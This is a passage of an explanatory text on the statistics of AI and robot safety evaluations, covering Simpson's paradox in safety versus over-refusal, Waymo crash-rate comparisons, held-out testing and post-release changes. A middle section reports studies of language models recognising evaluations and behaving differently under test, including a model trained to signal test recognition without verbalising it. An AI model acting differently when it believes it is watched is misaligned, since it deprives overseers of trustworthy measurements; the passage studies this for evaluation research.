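| B2 | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| B3 | 85% | 10% | 30% |

Within each family, Pearson's correlation is exactly −1 in both versions of the data. Across all six models it is −0.12 in the first version, because violation rates differ much more between the families than within them. In the last column, where the more dangerous family also refuses more, the pooled correlation is +0.70. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship weakens, disappears or reverses when groups are combined.

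Both figures are correct. A hospital choosing among all available models needs the pooled relationship, and it can find models that are both safer and more willing than others. A developer adjusting the next version of one model cares more about the relationship within that model's family, where greater caution may reduce willingness. Pooling scenarios can cause the same problem. If a robot's collisions rise with speed in every room, but it drives faster in the emptier rooms, the pooled data could show fewer collisions at higher speeds.

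The evidence for the two family trade-offs is limited. The 95% interval is −0.99 to −0.27 for Claude and −0.98 to −0.03 for Gemini, and the formula for these intervals is rough with only seven models. The study's p-values of 0.007 and 0.023 match a standard approximation. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasts by language models, uses exact permutation tests for groups of ten or fewer because approximations overstate significance at that size. If no rates are tied, an exact test using all 5,040 possible orderings of seven models gives p-values of 0.012 and 0.034.

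The researchers also chose to examine these two families after noticing high over-refusal in some of their members, such as Claude Opus 4.6 at 33.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 46.3%. A pattern that suggested a hypothesis can't provide an independent test of it. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their analyses as exploratory and uncorrected for multiple comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction for the study's seven family groups, neither exact p-value would be below 0.05.

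### Are safety and compliance "largely independent"?

Nakao and Takemoto conclude from the correlation of −0.10 that safety and compliance with harmless requests are "largely independent" across models. A nonsignificant correlation can't establish this independence, and the 95% interval runs from −0.32 to 0.14.

An equivalence test needs a margin, which is the range of correlations considered too small to matter. *Links between problem gambling and spending on booster packs*, a study of card game players, used a margin of −0.2 to 0.2, and one of its 95% intervals, from −0.003 to 0.155, lay entirely within that range. For the hospital robot, even the narrower 90% interval that equivalence tests normally use runs from −0.29 to 0.10, so the data don't rule out a correlation below −0.2. They narrowly rule out correlations beyond ±0.3. If the true correlation were zero, the researchers would need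 about 210 independent models to have an 80% chance of passing the test with the ±0.2 margin.

Independence also requires more than a correlation of zero. The six imaginary models, for example, have almost no pooled correlation but a perfect trade-off within each family. The data support only the narrower claim that there was no strong overall trend among these 72 models.

The researchers' main point was that the safest models weren't simply refusing everything. The over-refusal rates show this directly, which makes them better evidence than a correlation. Only one of the 72 models refused more than half of the harmless requests, and several of those with the lowest violation rates refused few. Few safety studies collect the matched harmless instructions needed to show this.

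Other studies disagree about the overall relationship. Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance, and write that a model's refusal rate provides "essentially no information" about its vulnerability. With 21 models, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% of harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 30% of toxic ones, while Airavata refused 41% of harmless prompts and still complied harmfully with 12% of toxic ones.

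*SSP-Bench* reports that models with higher safety scores refused more harmless questions, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.84. If this correlation used the same 20 models that the paper's 190 pairs imply, its confidence interval is 0.58 to 0.94. If safety were measured by violation rates instead, the correlation would be negative, and its interval wouldn't overlap with the one from the hospital study.

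The difference may come from the measures. *SSP-Bench* describes its safest models as those that refuse more harmful prompts, and it tests over-refusal with harmless questions that are close to harmful ones, so a model inclined to refuse will refuse both. Al Hasan and Biswas count any harmless answer to a toxic prompt as safe, whether or not the model refuses, which weakens the link between safety scores and refusal. The harmless instructions in the hospital study are ordinary requests that help patients, so even a cautious model has less reason to refuse them. The studies also test different mixes of models, which alone can change the size of a correlation or remove it, as the two families in the hospital study show.

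## Comparing crash rates on public roads

A robot evaluator can run the knife scenario 20 times with a safeguard and 20 times without it, but nobody can do this with driverless taxis on public roads. The company decides where and when its cars drive, other traffic creates the hazards, and the baseline is the crash rate of human drivers in roughly the same places. There are no trials to count, so researchers divide crashes by miles driven. A lower crash rate can reflect better driving, easier roads, or a difference in which crashes people report.

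### Crashes as a count over miles

Researchers usually start from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently at a steady average rate. Suppose a fleet has 30 crashes in 50 million miles, and human drivers in the same area have 1.5 crashes per million miles. At the human rate, the fleet would have had 75 crashes, so the rate ratio is 30/75 = 0.40, a 60% reduction.

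The 95% interval contains the long-run averages that could plausibly produce a count of 30. It runs from 20.2, where a count of 30 or more would occur 2.5% of the time, to 42.8, where a count of 30 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 75 gives an interval for the rate ratio of 0.27 to 0.57.

A regression gives the same estimate and can take in other factors:

ln(expected crashes) = ln(miles) + a + b × driverless.

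The term ln(miles) is an offset, meaning its coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling the miles doubles the expected crashes. With miles in millions, a is ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41, and b, the log of the rate ratio, is ln(0.40) ≈ −0.92. Both a and b can vary by city, as they varied by scenario in the logistic models.

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, uses a model of this kind to set insurance prices for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The data cover 648 crashes over about 116 million miles in four cities. The model has varying effects for city and software version, because an update can change how every car in the fleet drives. With partial pooling, each city's own record gets a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46 in its estimate, so even 116 million miles in total leave a good deal of uncertainty about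 a single city.

### When crashes come in bunches

Real crash counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. Rain, roadworks or a bad software release can raise the crash rate for weeks. Suppose the invented fleet drove 5 million miles in each of ten months, with 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 9 crashes. The mean is 3 and the variance is 6.7, but under a Poisson distribution the two would be about equal. If the crash rate were steady, the counts would vary at least this much only about 2% of the time.

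The negative binomial model allows for this by letting the true rate differ from month to month. If μ is the expected count, its variance is

μ + α × μ²,

where α measures the extra variation and a value of zero gives the Poisson model. Here α is about (6.7 − 3)/9, or 0.41. The rate ratio is still 0.40, but the interval widens from 0.27–0.57 to about 0.23–0.68.

As with scenarios in the household data, the narrower interval applies to the ten months observed and the wider one to other months like them. Readers can't calculate α from the total of 30 crashes alone, so they can't tell how much wider the published interval might need to be.

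### The human benchmark

The human rate is also an estimate. If the figure of 1.5 per million came from only 60 crashes in 40 million miles, the standard error of the log rate ratio would be √(1/30 + 1/60), or 0.22, and the interval would be 0.26 to 0.62. With a benchmark of thousands of crashes, the second fraction would be close to zero. In a Waymo demonstration using 34 of its own crashes, the interval hardly changes once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles.

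City benchmarks cover billions of miles, so their sampling error is trivial. The danger is that they measure the wrong thing, which confidence intervals don't account for. One useful check is to calculate how wrong the benchmark would have to be to overturn the result. In the invented example, the interval would reach 1 only if the true human rate were 0.86 per million instead of 1.5.

The most obvious mismatch between crash data for automated vehicles and human drivers is in reporting. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required operators of automated vehicles to report crashes, and until June 2025 the rule covered almost any physical contact. Human drivers report far less, and NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

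Rates can also differ in whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, they have one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then collides with a vehicle outside its fleet also has one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing that with the human rate of one crash per 200 miles would wrongly make the driverless car look twice as dangerous. Waymo cites national figures for 2022 of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so this mistake would make a fleet that drove exactly like people look about three-quarters worse.

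The usual human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so comparing driverless cars with it measures what would happen if the cars replaced traffic as it is. The comparison doesn't show whether the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Researchers can't easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

### Two studies of the same cars

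Most of the evidence is about Waymo because it publishes its mileage, which other operators mostly don't. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, part of Waymo's own research programme, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. They sorted crashes into eleven types and compared the rate of each with a human rate from police reports and state mileage figures. They raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for unreported ones, and weighted the benchmark toward the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

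Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes in which anyone was hurt, about 183 compared with the 1,024 expected from the human benchmark. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the Poisson interval for the reduction is 79% to 85%. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes in the human rate, the reduction would still be about 74%.

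The reduction varies widely by crash type. There were 15 intersection crashes with injuries against an expected 404, a reduction of 96%, and 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries against an expected 169, a reduction of 48%. There were 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, against an expected 13. The rate ratio for these is about 0.7, but its interval, from 0.3 to 1.3, is too wide to tell whether the rate fell.

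Serious injuries are rarer still. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, but this is based on about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58. It lists a case as "unknown" if it could not get the police report in time, so a handful of late reports could change the percentage noticeably. In Atlanta, it reports a 100% reduction. Its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there, and human drivers would be expected to have only about 2 such crashes over that distance, so zero crashes is compatible with a true rate almost twice the human one.

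Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor crashes from Waymo's rate instead of raising the human rate. Their preprint, *Rise of the machines*, comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. The researchers read the accounts of crashes that operators sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles, they answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

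That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same four urban areas had 4.06 per million, excluding motorways. The rate ratio is 0.32, a reduction of 68%, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.40. The interval matches the Poisson formula for 64 crashes, so it doesn't allow for overdispersion or errors of judgment.

The result depends heavily on those judgments. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample would put Waymo's rate about 83% above the human one, while counting only the 25 that the researchers firmly called "yes" would put it 88% below. The first figure is unfair because it compares Waymo crashes of any severity with human crashes serious enough for a police report. Teoh and colleagues included the "maybe" cases to be cautious, and as a check they looked for signs of police involvement in the records. They found such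 signs in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases, which suggests that their cut-off was, if anything, too strict on Waymo.

The table shows some of their results by crash type. The expected counts come from applying the human rates to Waymo's mileage.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Rate ratio and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
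| T-bone or angle | 23 | 59 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Head-on | 3 | 7 | 0.45 (0.14 to 1.38) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 4 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

The first three rows support a reduction, but the last three contain too little data to show much. The abstract reports that Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was "40% lower" but doesn't mention that the interval includes the possibility of no difference.

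The results by city have the same weakness. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles, 35% below in San Francisco and 3% above in Austin. The Austin figure comes from 2 crashes in about half a million miles, and its interval runs from roughly one-eighth to nearly four times the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there.

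Different mixes of cities don't explain the overall result. Weighting the human rate in each city by Waymo's mileage there changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%. But the difference between Phoenix and San Francisco is too large to attribute to chance, with a p-value of about 0.0002 on these counts.

That difference may come as much from the benchmark as from the cars. The San Francisco benchmark that Teoh and colleagues used covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. Their human rate for injury crashes is 1.27 per million miles, while the human rate Waymo uses is 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes raises 1.27 only to about 1.9, so most of the gap must come from other choices, probably mainly the choice of streets. In Phoenix, the same correction explains almost all of the gap between the two benchmarks. Measured against Waymo's benchmarks,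 injury crashes are down more in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%), the reverse of what Teoh and colleagues found. Neither study therefore establishes where the cars improve most on human drivers.

Injury rates are also harder to compare because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS analysis, 31 had no occupants. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit if the trip had to happen anyway, but it isn't evidence of more careful driving, and extra empty trips could add to traffic.

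The two studies both find a large overall reduction, even though they use different benchmarks and different rules for which crashes count. But they use the same crash reports and the same mileage from Waymo, so an error in either source would affect both studies. The results also don't carry over to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than human drivers, while cars from Cruise, a rival that later stopped driverless operation, had a much higher rate than human drivers.

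### Why shares of crashes can't give crash rates

For operators that don't publish mileage, researchers can still ask what share of crashes is of each type. The link between shares and rates is

ratio of shares = rate ratio for that type / rate ratio for all crashes.

In the IIHS data, T-bone and angle crashes made up 36% of Waymo's crashes and 29% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's share was about 24% higher even though its rate of these crashes per mile was 61% lower. This is because its rate of other crashes was lower by an even larger percentage. A reader who saw only the shares might conclude that Waymo's cars had a problem at junctions.

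In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compares these shares for every operator of automated driving systems (ADS) that reports to NHTSA. The main comparison is between 828 ADS crashes from 2021 to 2024 and a national sample of police-reported crashes of human-driven vehicles. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used each written account to sort the crash into one of the regulator's types.

The paper is most useful as an example of a robustness check. Jang used five definitions of a serious crash. Three require an injury or an opened airbag, though two of these also accept a towed vehicle. The other two depend on whether a reasonable person would have called the police. A sixth analysis reweights the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which driverless cars operate. Jang ran all six with two definitions of "driverless", because Waymo and Cruise fill in that part of the form differently.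 The narrower definition selects 455 Waymo crashes and one other crash.

Two differences appeared in all twelve analyses. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share under the broader definition of "driverless". Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share.

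Other differences disappeared when Jang changed the definition of a serious crash. When a crash counted as serious if any vehicle was towed, backing crashes seemed to be 10.3 times over-represented among driverless cars, and sideswipes between vehicles going the same way 2.2 times. But companies often tow a driverless car because it can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. Of the 2,450 crashes in the full set, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791, and the other vehicle in 159. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained in the sample, and the sideswipe figure fell to 0.34.

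A finding that holds under every definition can still be wrong if all the definitions share an error. The language model assigned the right crash type in only 74% of the cases that Jang could check against other fields in the reports. For single-vehicle crashes, correcting its errors makes the difference larger. Turning crashes are harder to check. Counting every left turn and U-turn as a turn across another's path gives an upper limit that doesn't rely on the model, but in the reweighted analysis this limit is above the human share. Jang acknowledges that the turning result is less secure in that analysis.

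Jang also estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in how often driverless and human crashes involve an injury.

### How many miles would it take to compare deaths?

Deaths are too rare for these methods to work quickly. In *Driving to safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were reliable, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

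Showing that the rate is no worse than the human rate takes fewer miles than estimating it precisely. To estimate a rate to within 20% of its value with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about 96 events, from (1.96/0.20)². At the human rate, 96 deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide the evidence before companies put the cars on sale.

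Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million, though a fleet of taxis in service drove them, not a hundred test cars. The 275 million applies only if nobody dies, and one death raises the distance to about 435 million miles. The IIHS data contain no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but the expected number at the human rate for those cities was only 1.1, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

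In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. No company would put a car on the road without earlier evidence that it was safe, so the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to that evidence. The contributor and colleagues calculated this in a later paper, but strong claims remained hard to prove, and the answer depended heavily on how much confidence the earlier evidence justified.

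### Harm that never reached significance

Road safety researchers have also made the opposite error, treating weak evidence of harm as evidence of safety. *The Harm Done by Tests of Significance* (Hauer, 2004) describes how US states came to let drivers turn right at a red light in the 1970s. A study for Virginia found that crashes at 20 intersections rose from 308 to 337 after the change. The increase wasn't statistically significant, so the researchers treated it as no increase. Other small studies also found nonsignificant increases, which officials took as reassurance while more states adopted the rule.

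A simple Poisson calculation on the Virginia counts gives a p-value of about 0.25 and a rate ratio of 1.09, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.28. The counts were therefore compatible with anything from 6% fewer crashes to 28% more. Four studies with these same counts would each have found no significant increase, but pooled they would have had 1,232 crashes before and 1,348 after, a significant increase with a p-value of about 0.02. Larger studies later found roughly 20% more crashes involving right-turning vehicles, and about 60% more in which such vehicles hit pedestrians.

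Readers could make the same mistake with the cyclist row in the IIHS table, since its interval reaches 3.69. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer around cyclists came from data on more driving. By June 2026, Waymo had counted 9 injury crashes involving cyclists, compared with the 65 expected from its benchmark.

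## What a significant reduction does not establish

In the invented data, violations fell from 25% to 10% over the ten scenarios, and chance is a very poor explanation for that. A company would like to conclude that the robot is now safer in people's homes. Even if the judge labelled every trial correctly, that conclusion needs three more premises, and the claim that the robot is safe enough to sell needs a fourth:

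- The tested scenarios resemble the ones the robot will meet in use.
- The robot behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.
- Neither the robot nor the people around it have changed since the test.
- The remaining violations are rare enough and mild enough to accept.

The p-value doesn't bear on any of these, because it compares two sets of trials that both took place under test conditions.

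### Do the tested scenarios resemble real use?

Random sampling gives the best support for this premise. Suppose a company has a log of every job its robots did in 500 homes last year, and an evaluator picks 50 of those jobs at random. Every job had a known chance of selection, so the scenario-level interval applies to the jobs in the log, but not to jobs missing from it, such as those that owners wouldn't trust a robot with until it had a safeguard.

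Hand-picked scenarios have no known chance of selection, so the interval describes only the hypothetical population discussed earlier. A program can also generate scenarios at random. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of robot-arm safety, assembles simulated scenes from 953 objects and 462 pairings of a human hand with a held object. Its program varies the layout, lighting and camera position at random and has produced 7,603 different scenes. A random draw from this program is a true random sample, but only of the scenes it can produce, which exclude any hazard that nobody wrote into it.

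Even when the list includes the right situations, it may include them in the wrong proportions. Suppose that folding laundry, stacking plates and loading knives into the dishwasher each make up 30% of a household's jobs, and the other seven invented scenarios share the remaining 10% equally. At the observed rates, the safeguard would raise the household's violation rate from 6.4% to 10%. An evaluator who knows how often each situation occurs can do this calculation with the existing trials, but the calculation can't account for situations that nobody tested.

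Small changes to a scene can greatly reduce a policy's success rate. LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot-arm tasks, tests policies on their training tasks with the objects shifted almost imperceptibly. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects, starting positions, instructions, tasks and surroundings more noticeably. Policies that had succeeded more than 90% of the time fell to 0% in some conditions. With the objects moved, the policy π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one suite, where the other two policies always failed.

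The policies seem to have memorised movements. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

No statistics on the original test could have predicted this collapse, just as none could have predicted that the T-shirt-folding policy would fail after its lab was reorganised. The collapse is evidence about task performance rather than safety, since a robot that grasps at air has failed its task but has not necessarily broken a safety rule. A safeguard learned from similar training data might be just as fragile, but showing that would require counting violations under the changed conditions.

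*ShieldVLA* (2026) tests a safeguard that steers a robot into a recovery movement when it predicts danger. The tests used colours and lighting the robot had not seen in training, with 200 episodes for each variant. Task success fell by at most 4 percentage points. On the fetching tasks, the safety cost still rose, but only about a third as much as with a rival method. This is useful direct evidence that the safeguard tolerates changes such as a purple obstacle or a dim room, but the hazards themselves stayed the same.

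Evaluators can also repeat a simulated result on a physical robot. In *HazardArena* (2026), a robot arm received safe instructions and matching dangerous ones, such as mixing cleaning products, with 100 trials per condition. After training on safe tasks alone, it completed the dangerous instructions 39.6% of the time on average. With refusals added to the training, that rate fell to 0.4%, while success on the safe instructions stayed at about 47%.

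The reduction appeared in all five families of tasks and is far too large to be due to chance within them. A claim about other families rests on only five observations, and although all five are improvements, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.06. The measure also counts only completed dangerous tasks, so it would miss a robot arm that spilled bleach but didn't finish the task.

### Leaving out whole families of scenarios

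Evaluators can check how well a result transfers by withholding an entire family of scenarios during development, then testing on that family. Withholding random trials is a much weaker check, because near copies of those trials remain in the training data.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared testing on prompts withheld at random with testing on whole withheld datasets. The study used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets to test detectors that read a language model's internal activity to flag malicious prompts. Fomin scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen malicious prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. One detector's AUC fell from 0.996 with prompts withheld at random to 0.912 with whole datasets withheld, so the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

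This was partly because many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained only to identify the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time. Among six datasets with official test sets, accuracy on a withheld dataset was between 1 and 25 points lower than on the ordinary test.

An evaluator can run a version of this check on the invented data. They leave out one scenario, predict its reduction from the average of the other nine, and compare the prediction with the result. For the laundry scenario, the prediction is an 18-point fall, but violations rose by 15 points. Across all ten scenarios, the predictions miss by about 18 points on average, which is more than the 15-point average reduction. Some of that error is noise from having only 20 trials on each side, but the predictions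 are still too inaccurate to justify promising a 15-point reduction in a new scenario. Variation between scenarios also made the prediction interval calculated earlier wide.

Leaving out families has limits of its own:

- The evaluator decides where one family ends and the next begins. If "laundry beside a baby" is withheld but "laundry beside a toddler" isn't, the test is too easy.
- The result describes transfer among the families on the list. A family that nobody thought of could be harder than any of them.
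- Withheld scenarios wear out. A developer who sees the results and adjusts the safeguard has begun to train on them.

The usual remedy for the last problem is to keep the test data away from developers. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme of this kind, in which outside experts contribute test data and NIST runs the models on it. Developers can submit a model but can't see the data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

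### Does the system behave the same way when tested?

A language model may recognise that it is being tested and answer differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment and often identified their purpose, according to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025).

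Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open-weight models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Some of this ability was only recognition of format, such as multiple-choice questions. In a separate set of prompts, where tests and real use came in the same formats, the best AUC was 0.622.

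Models rarely mention what they recognise. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of all six models they studied distinguished test prompts from real users' prompts, with an AUC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no hint of awareness. The UK institute AISI compared two versions of Claude Opus, and Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, quote the results:

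| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

An evaluator who counted only spontaneous remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen. Methods that look for awareness in a model's internal activity aren't yet reliable either. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its written reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried could reliably detect that recognition before the sign appeared.

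A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for safety statistics only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Apollo Research removed signs of this awareness from models' reasoning and found that misbehaviour increased. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing such signs had at most a small effect on the answers.

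Nayan and colleagues tested 35 models on harmful requests with different wording around them. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. When told that a grader would assess the response, they complied with 13.2%, which fits the suspicion that models behave better under test. But when told that the situation was real, they complied with only 12.2%. The paper describes benchmark scores as optimistic upper bounds on safety in use, and this second result doesn't support that as a general rule. (A prompt that insists the situation is real may itself look like a test.)

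All of these measurements concern language models. Language models plan the actions of some robots, including the one in the hospital study, but the measurements don't show that a policy turning camera images into arm movements can recognise a test.

The existing trials can't settle whether models behave the same way in real use, because they were all tests. Evaluators need either matched trials that look more and less like tests, or records of real use. A clear difference in behaviour between matched versions would show that signs of a test matter. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that they don't, since the model may have recognised both versions as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of AISI's own staff working with Claude Code, a programming assistant, for comparison. It warns that high-stakes tasks may look like tests however realistic the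 setting, because models probably don't do such work yet.

Sometimes an evaluator can't give a verdict. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

### Why more trials don't help

Suppose the household robot breaks the rule in 25% of baseline trials, both in tests and in use. With the safeguard, it breaks the rule in 10% of test trials but 16% of the time in use, because something about the test makes it more careful. The true reduction in use is 9 points, and the test measures 15 on average. The 6-point difference is a bias shared by every safeguarded trial. The typical error of the estimate is

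√(bias² + standard error²).

With 200 trials on each side, the root-mean-square error is √(6² + 3.7²), or about 7.1 points. With 2,000 trials it is √(6² + 1.2²), or 6.1 points, and no number of trials can bring it below 6. More trials also narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. The 95% interval would include the true 9 points about 63% of the time with 200 trials on each side, but less than 0.1% of the time with 2,000.

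Bias cancels out in the difference only if it is the same size in both systems, and there is often no reason to expect that. A safeguard that involves further training produces a different model, and the two versions of Claude Opus differed greatly in how often they identified a test.

### Changes after the test

A test result applies to one version of a system, used in one way. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues explain that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that can't account for real-world conditions. They recommend continuing to measure systems after release, through field studies and incident records, to catch unexpected behaviour and the effects of new settings. They also report that good methods for this are scarce and that organisations share little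 information about incidents.

Updates can remove a protection without anyone noticing. Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026), in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, studied language models that follow written instructions, called skills, to operate door locks, cameras and heaters in a simulated home. After upgrading to a better model, developers often delete instructions that it no longer seems to need. The researchers imitated this by deleting each clause whose removal left the completion of permitted tasks within a set margin. This removed about 95% or more of the clauses, and the models still did the permitted tasks well enough.

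The researchers then repeated the same requests with one condition no longer met, for example with a resident refusing consent to the camera. The four models took 38 forbidden actions in 432 such trials with the full instructions, compared with 265 with the shortened ones. The necessary permission had been in place in every trial used to approve the deletions, so the consent rule was never needed to block an action. No statistic from those trials could have distinguished a system that had the rule from one that didn't. Zhan and colleagues call this a support gap.

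People may also change their behavior in response to the safeguard. Parents who see the robot carry knives safely may stop moving their child out of the way. If the safeguard cuts violations from 25% to 10% of risky jobs, but the household then gives the robot two and a half times as many risky jobs, the number of violations stays the same.

The existing trials can show at most whether the violation rate changed during the test, and only if the evaluator recorded the dates. After an update, the evaluator has to run the scenarios again, with enough trials to detect a change. Records from real use can supply some of the missing evidence, but they are confounded in the same way as comparisons of crash rates.

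### A lower rate can still be too high

The existing trials can help most with the fourth premise, once someone has decided what violation rate is acceptable. Suppose the household robot may commit violations in at most 5% of trials, averaged over the ten scenarios. With the safeguard, it had 20 violations in 200 trials, which gives a Wilson interval of 7% to 15%. The whole interval is above 5%, so the robot still exceeds the limit, even though the same data show that the safeguard reduced violations.

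A safer policy can still break safety rules often. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) tested four robot policies and found that the more capable ones were generally safer. But every policy broke a safety rule in at least about 21% of runs, including at least 6% where it completed the task and at least 15% where it failed. A low average can also include a category with a much higher rate. After the safety training that Yin and colleagues tested, the policy still moved in 18.0% of scenes where something might fall, compared with 0.5% of scenes with a hand in danger.

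Zhan and colleagues use hypothesis tests to compare methods, and a separate pass-or-fail certificate to decide whether a shortened set of instructions is fit to use with a particular model. To pass, the model must take no forbidden actions in the test, and its success on permitted tasks may fall by no more than 10 percentage points. The researchers set both limits beforehand.

One comparison tested writing the rules into the model's instructions against having a separate program check permission just before each action. The program prevented every forbidden action. Safety results were better with the program for eight of twelve sets of instructions and worse for none (corrected p = 0.008). But one model, GPT-5.6-sol, completed only 27 of 36 permitted tasks with the program, down from 34 with the full instructions. Because of this 19-point fall, it failed the certificate, and according to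 the paper, "a statistically significant comparison cannot override a failed certificate".

Each model faced 108 forbidden requests, consisting of 36 different requests repeated three times. If all 108 were independent, a count of zero violations would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7%. The limit would be 8% if only the 36 different requests were independent, and 22% if only the twelve sets of instructions were. Zhan and colleagues state that the certificate covers the tested cases and doesn't bound future risk. The better argument for the program is its design, which makes a forbidden action impossible if every action has to pass through the program and the program's information is correct.

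The limit on lost usefulness also applies to the observed counts, with no allowance for chance. When the researchers combined the program with revised instructions, GPT-5.6-sol completed 31 of 36 permitted tasks. This fall of 8 percentage points was within the limit, but one more refusal would have exceeded it. With so few trials, the 95% interval for the change runs roughly from a 22-point fall to a 5-point rise, so the result would fail a non-inferiority test with the same margin.

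### When the average improves and the worst harm doesn't

A violation rate counts every violation equally. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated runs in which the robot completed the task. In one, it pressed too hard for a single control step. In the other, it knocked a nearby object out of place, and the object stayed displaced until the end of the run.

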